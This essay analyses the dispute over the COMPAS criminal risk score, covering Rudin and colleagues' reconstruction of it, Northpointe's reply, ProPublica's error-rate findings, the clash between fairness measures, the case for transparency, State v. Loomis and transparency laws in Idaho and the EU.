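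Shortly before ProPublica published its analysis, Northpointe told the reporters that the formula included education levels and whether a defendant had a job, but withheld the calculations. The public data did not contain this information, so ProPublica could not control for it.

In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues say that such missing inputs could "benevolently explain" why Black and white defendants with similar records got different scores. That is possible, but calling the explanation benevolent assumes too much. The missing inputs are answers about whether a person has a job, was ever suspended or expelled from school, and finds it hard to get work above minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues themselves warn that relying heavily on survey answers could create bias. If these answers raise Black defendants' scores, the formula can omit race and still produce a racial gap that ProPublica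 would have reason to report.

Rudin and her coauthors fault earlier researchers for fitting models to COMPAS scores without the missing questionnaire items, because measured variables can absorb the effects of unmeasured ones. Their lower-edge method avoids much of that problem for age, but the same criticism applies to their comparison with and without race, which includes people whose unseen answers affect their scores. The comparison supports the modest claim that COMPAS need not depend on race beyond age and criminal history, but it is much weaker evidence that the dependence is in fact small.

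Another approach is to examine many good imitations of COMPAS instead of seeking the best one. As Rudin and colleagues describe it, a 2019 study by Aaron Fisher, Rudin and Francesca Dominici considered all the models that approximate COMPAS well, a group much like a Rashomon set, and looked for those that depend most and least on race. The resulting range suits the problem better than a single answer, because researchers cannot tell from the data whether a good imitation that relies on race is closer to the real formula than one that barely uses it. The range still covers only the kinds of model and the variables that the researchers have.

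### Northpointe's technical reply

In their 2020 reply for the company, Jackson and Mendoza also challenged the reconstruction. In passages quoted in the rejoinder from Rudin and her co-authors, they say that Rudin's team mistook "a clearly informal description" for a technical one. They wrote that the guide is for practitioners and that discussing "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond its scope. Rudin and her co-authors replied that the description was an equation, and that a practitioner or reporter could easily read it as they had. They also took the remark about transformations as a sign that COMPAS may use a curve for age. That seems a fair reading, so the company's reply supports their main technical finding more than it undermines it.

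Jackson and Mendoza's second objection was stronger. Rudin and her coauthors had checked that their curve captured the whole effect of age by predicting the rest of the score with and without current age. Boosting's error on the general score was 0.507 with age and 0.513 without it, and they took this to mean that no effect of age was left. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that the models "without age" still included age at first arrest. The two ages are the same for anyone arrested for the first time, so those models could recover much of the information about current age that they were meant to exclude.

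The authors replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. This does not fully answer the objection, because a variable can reveal a person's age even if COMPAS gives it no direct weight. The curve has a related problem, because the people on the lower edge were mostly first-time arrestees. Their current age and age at first arrest rise together, so the edge alone cannot show how much of the slope is due to each. The 0.34-point difference between a 27-year-old and a 33-year-old is therefore most reliable when both people have just been arrested for the first time.

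Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the authors had counted charges. One arrest can lead to several charges, so their count could be higher than the one COMPAS used. They reran part of the analysis, treating all charges with the same date as one arrest. Their plot of the remainder of the general score against criminal involvement then had a somewhat clearer lower edge. They concluded that cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history, which makes their earlier finding of a weak dependence on it less secure.

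Measuring criminal history by arrests instead of charges could also shrink the apparent effect of race. If charges are a poor measure, race may have improved the predictions partly by standing in for arrests that the models had miscounted. The rejoinder does not use arrests to repeat the comparison with and without race, and even that test would lack the 22 answers on work, education and substance abuse.

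## Should transparency come before other kinds of fairness?

An agency can publish a formula and also test whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one group, so transparency rarely competes with other kinds of fairness. Rudin and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2020 that transparency should come first. They said that people can debate a score's fairness more easily when they know the formula, whichever definition of fairness they prefer, and that a decision is fairer simply because the affected person can check it. The case for letting people check their scores is strong, but the claim about debate is only partly right, because much of what matters about a score's fairness appears only in its results.

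### A model that uses only age

To show how a known formula helps, Rudin and her co-authors tested one of the simplest possible. It predicts a new arrest within two years for anyone aged 24 or younger, and no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward data, its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. By ProPublica's test, the rule is therefore unfair, even though it uses only age. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger, so the rule wrongly predicts a new arrest for more of those who will not have one.

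ProPublica's gaps for COMPAS were about twice as large, at 22 and 20 points. But the CORELS lists, which rely mainly on age and prior offenses, have gaps about as large as those of COMPAS. A score can produce the whole imbalance without using race or any secret input, so we cannot tell from the error rates alone whether COMPAS does anything worse. The rates still show who bears the mistakes, which was ProPublica's main complaint, and a Black defendant wrongly marked as higher risk is harmed just as much when the reason is his age.

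Rudin and her co-authors also argue that ProPublica undercut its own finding. ProPublica's regression adjusted for age and criminal record, which suggests to them that it would have accepted a score based on those two factors, but its comparison of error rates did not adjust for either. This argument is weak because reporters can ask both whether similar defendants get different scores and which group suffers more of the mistakes. Adjusting for age to answer the first question does not concede that age is a fair basis for detention.

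The 2020 paper considers a compromise of requiring equal error rates within each age group, but notes that any policy aimed at young people would still fall disproportionately on Black people. A public formula makes this choice easier to see, but ProPublica measured the imbalance in COMPAS without the formula, from scores and arrest records.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

Publishing the formula would not end the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe, because their measures conflict whenever two groups have different rearrest rates. Suppose two groups have rearrest rates of 51 and 39 percent, as in Broward. In both groups, a score marks as higher risk 60 percent of the people who are later rearrested, and 60 percent of the people it marks are rearrested. Among people who are not rearrested, the score would then mark 42 percent of the first group as higher risk, but only 26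 percent of the second.

In the first group, 510 people will have a new arrest and the score catches 306 of them. Those 306 are 60 percent of everyone marked, so it marks 510 people in all, 204 of them wrongly. That is 42 percent of the 490 people with no new arrest. In the second group, it catches 234 of 390 and marks 390 people in all, 156 of them wrongly, or 26 percent of the 610 with no new arrest. The score treats the groups equally on two measures, and the third comes out 16 points apart. In general:

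false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the group's rearrest rate and v is the share of marked people who are rearrested. If p differs between groups and the other two quantities on the right are equal, the false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives or marks nobody who is rearrested.

Rudin and her co-authors see conflicts between measures of fairness as a reason to secure transparency first, since an agency can achieve it. That timing is sensible, but an agency that adopts a score has already struck some balance between the measures, whether or not anyone debates it.

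### Errors that nobody can correct

A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed a wrong entry on his form only after the decision, and he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the entry had affected his score. Rudin and her co-authors point out that he needed the formula as well as the inputs. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) reports that defendants receive their final scores but typically have no right to see the calculations or even the input data.

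Rudin and colleagues also found people in Broward whose violence scores looked too low for their records. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and scored 1, the lowest possible. Another scored 1 despite a prior charge of attempted first-degree murder, and later faced charges of kidnapping and armed sexual battery. The researchers argue that such scores should be impossible unless someone entered the criminal history wrongly or COMPAS omitted it. Northpointe's guide lists only the two age variables as lowering a score, and the age curve the researchers reconstructed is nearly flat among older people.

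Calling these scores "impossible" is too strong, because a score of 1 covers a range of raw scores, and an older person could have some points for violence and stay within it. The paper's reconstruction of COMPAS also suggested that the model may give criminal history little weight, and elsewhere the paper acknowledges that these scores may not be errors. The cases are better evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether a strange score comes from a typing mistake or from the formula.

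If typing errors are independent and occur at Rudin's assumed rate of 1 percent per item, the chance of at least one error among n items is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 73 percent for a form with 130 items, 23 percent for the items behind the violent score, and 3 percent for a model with three inputs. The 2020 paper's claim that a 1 percent error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every questionnaire is an exaggeration, because about 37 percent of 130-item forms would have two or more.

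The 1 percent rate is only an illustration, and the 3 percent figure probably understates the risk of error in the short model, because a clerk has to compile one of its entries, the count of prior offenses, from court records. A single mistake can also affect the short model more. Typing three priors instead of four changes the CORELS prediction for a 40-year-old from arrest to no arrest, while one wrong answer among 26 may barely change a COMPAS score.

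Rudin and her co-authors report a data-entry error in a simple public scoring system in California. Someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history, making it look much shorter than it was. The court released him, and according to the paper he murdered a bystander before his trial. Having a short, public formula did not prevent the mistake. Asking fewer questions makes errors less likely, and publishing the formula helps people find errors and prove that they mattered. But defendants have reason to look only for errors that raise their scores, not to report those that lower them, so prosecutors would have to check too.

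Seeing a formula does not always help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had online participants estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This counts against the idea that judges will spot a bad prediction just because they can see the formula, but it is less relevant to a prisoner checking facts about his own life.

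Expert review has a better record. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) describe New York City's software for analyzing mixed DNA samples. The city dropped the software after a federal judge ordered it to disclose the code and reviewers found serious flaws. Outside analysts also found significant errors in a breathalyzer's code after the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered its release. Neither program produced risk scores, but in both cases secrecy had hidden mistakes that affected criminal evidence.

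### Can a simple model hide unfairness?

In an invited commentary published with the 2020 paper in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, Chouldechova argued that simplicity might reduce other kinds of fairness, and that bias from unrepresentative data may be as hard to detect in a simple model as in a black box. She pointed to studies of a health-care algorithm and of commercial face-analysis systems, in which researchers had used basic statistics on the results to find unfairness without needing the formula.

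Rudin and colleagues replied that bias is often much easier to find in an interpretable model. They doubted that ProPublica would have written its article if COMPAS had been a known function of age and criminal history. That is speculation, and it does not answer the point about data. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, their counts of prior offenses are inflated. Anyone can read "more than three priors" in a rule list, but finding the inflation takes evidence about policing.

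The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg made a more formal argument in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019). A simple rule treats different people as if they were the same, and in their model some more complex rule is always more efficient and fairer to the disadvantaged group. Rudin and her co-authors object that this argument starts with a complex rule and then simplifies it, whereas an analyst could search the Rashomon set of about equally accurate models for one that is also simple and fair.

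An interpretable model with smaller racial gaps than COMPAS may exist, but nothing guarantees it. The Broward results don't include one, since the CORELS lists reproduced the gaps in COMPAS. An analyst could search for a list with smaller gaps, but when rearrest rates differ between groups, narrowing one gap can widen another.

More recent work supports Chouldechova's other objection, that scores only inform decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that researchers should judge such systems by their effects on decisions and outcomes, because an accurate prediction may improve neither. Officials who disagree with a reform can ignore the score. Green argues in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* that these tools fail to make decisions objective because using them creates many new points of discretion. A public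 formula would leave this discretion in place.

Rudin and her co-authors accept that people must make the final decision, and see this as a reason for interpretability. A judge who knows how many points a defendant got for age and past crimes can better decide how much to allow for a new drug treatment program, while a judge who can't see how the score was calculated has to guess. This argument is plausible, but the apartment experiment suggests it needs to be tested on judges.

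### The other commentators

Shawn Bushway, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, worried about scores that depend only on a person's past. Such a score does not improve when someone completes a reentry program, and it can become outdated as new programs change who reoffends. Rudin and her coauthors answered that the interpretable models they favor need not be limited to age and criminal history, and that they would include program records where these are reliable. Where they are not, judges could adjust the score. One option is to let judges lower the estimated risk because of mitigating facts but never raise it. This would limit arbitrary increases, but it would also stop a judge from responding to a credible new threat.

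Greg Ridgeway of the University of Pennsylvania objected that the paper had treated COMPAS as only a risk assessment, when it also identifies what help people need. equivant makes the same point in defending such tools. Rudin and her co-authors replied that they knew this but doubted that the needs assessment required so much private information, such as the criminal histories of family members, which a Wisconsin version of the form asks about. They suggested asking people directly whether they would benefit from drug treatment, and thought one or two good questions might be enough for some programs, but conceded that nobody would know until someone tried it. Ridgeway's objection therefore supports asking more questions, but it doesn't justify hiding how the risk score uses the answers.

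Sarah Desmarais of North Carolina State University thought COMPAS was getting too much attention, since it has obvious flaws and agencies have better alternatives. Rudin and her coauthors agreed, but said this was obvious mainly to criminal justice experts. They wrote that almost none of the literature on algorithmic fairness that followed ProPublica's article considers transparency. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* does include transparency among its ten requirements for these tools, but places it alongside measures against bias, not ahead of them.

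### *Loomis* and the secret score in court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant argued that basing his sentence on COMPAS violated his right to due process. The state supreme court allowed judges to use the score because it was only advisory. It did not make Northpointe disclose the formula, but it required a written warning that the company treats the tool as proprietary and does not reveal how it weighs each factor.

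In his 2020 commentary, Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, pointed out the irony that the court relied on judges' freedom to discount the score when a judge understands a secret calculation no better than the defense does. Northpointe says that agencies have full access, but that doesn't help the judge or the defense. Judges know from the warning to be careful, but they can't tell from it whether the score is wrong in the case before them.

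*Loomis* was also a poor test of Rudin's argument. According to Garrett and Rudin, the defense asked for the source code but not for information about how COMPAS worked or how its makers developed it. The court assumed the score gave judges useful additional information, and did not ask whether a public model would have predicted as well.

### Rudin's two proposals

In 2019, Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

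The ban depends on what counts as equal performance. Read literally, it would allow the black box that narrowly beat the best interpretable models in Kentucky, so lawmakers would have to decide how small a difference to ignore. The reporting duty avoids this problem and would give courts the comparison that *Loomis* lacked. But a company could still make the interpretable models look weak by building them badly, so someone independent would have to run the test.

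One objection is that companies will not develop models they cannot keep secret. Rudin accepts that a ban applied too broadly could reduce industry's involvement. For criminal justice, she proposes that governments pay a lump sum for a model and release it, and she notes that academics already do such work for free. Patents are another possible solution, and Northpointe reportedly tried to make its model public under one. A patent discloses an invention in return for a temporary exclusive right to it, so the company could publish the formula and still charge others to use it.

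Another objection is that people will game a formula once they know it. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should be hard to change except through real improvement, as when someone raises a credit score by becoming more creditworthy. This answer works for age and past convictions, which defendants cannot change by lying. It works less well for COMPAS's questions about jobs and drug use, since a defendant who knew which answers added points could give different ones. This is a reason to leave easily faked answers out of a risk score. Keeping the formula secret offers weak protection, because most people can guess that admitting to a drug problem will not help them.

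Garrett and Rudin later turned the ban into a legal presumption. They call an interpretable system a "glass box" and argue that the government should have to show something like a compelling interest before using anything else in a criminal case. Possible exceptions include national security, or a future black box that is much more accurate. The presumption puts the burden on the side that can produce the evidence. Their constitutional argument is weakest where courts use COMPAS, because they acknowledge that due process requires less at bail and sentencing than at trial. They therefore also call for legislation. In 2024, they knew of no proposed statute that would require both validation and interpretability.

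### What the law requires in 2026

European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which probably does not cover a score that a judge weighs with other evidence. Rudin also noted that the law does not clearly require explanations to be accurate. The EU's AI Act goes further and already bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, although a score that also counts past offenses may fall outside the ban.

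The Act also classes many law-enforcement systems as high-risk and requires that their users be able to interpret the output. Garrett and Rudin, writing about a draft, hoped regulators would interpret this as requiring the actual factors behind each prediction instead of a post-hoc explanation. An amendment has postponed these duties until at least December 2027, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

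*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. Idaho took the opposite approach in 2019, becoming the first state to pass a law specifically on transparency in pretrial risk tools, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). Idaho Code's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019) requires the records used to build and validate a tool to be open to public inspection and testing. It also lets the parties in a case review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score, and stops companies from using trade secrecy to block that review. The section was still in the code in 2026.

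The law would not have helped Rodríguez or the defendant in *Loomis* even if they had lived in Idaho, because it covers neither parole nor sentencing. It also does not require a model that people can understand, so a county could apparently comply by disclosing a neural network with millions of weights.

As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *H0118* (2019) would have required the state to formally validate a tool as "free of bias" before using it. *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* replaced that text with the section on transparency. The original rule would have needed a definition of bias, since no realistic score could satisfy both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's while rearrest rates differ between groups. A company can hand over its records without anyone first defining bias.
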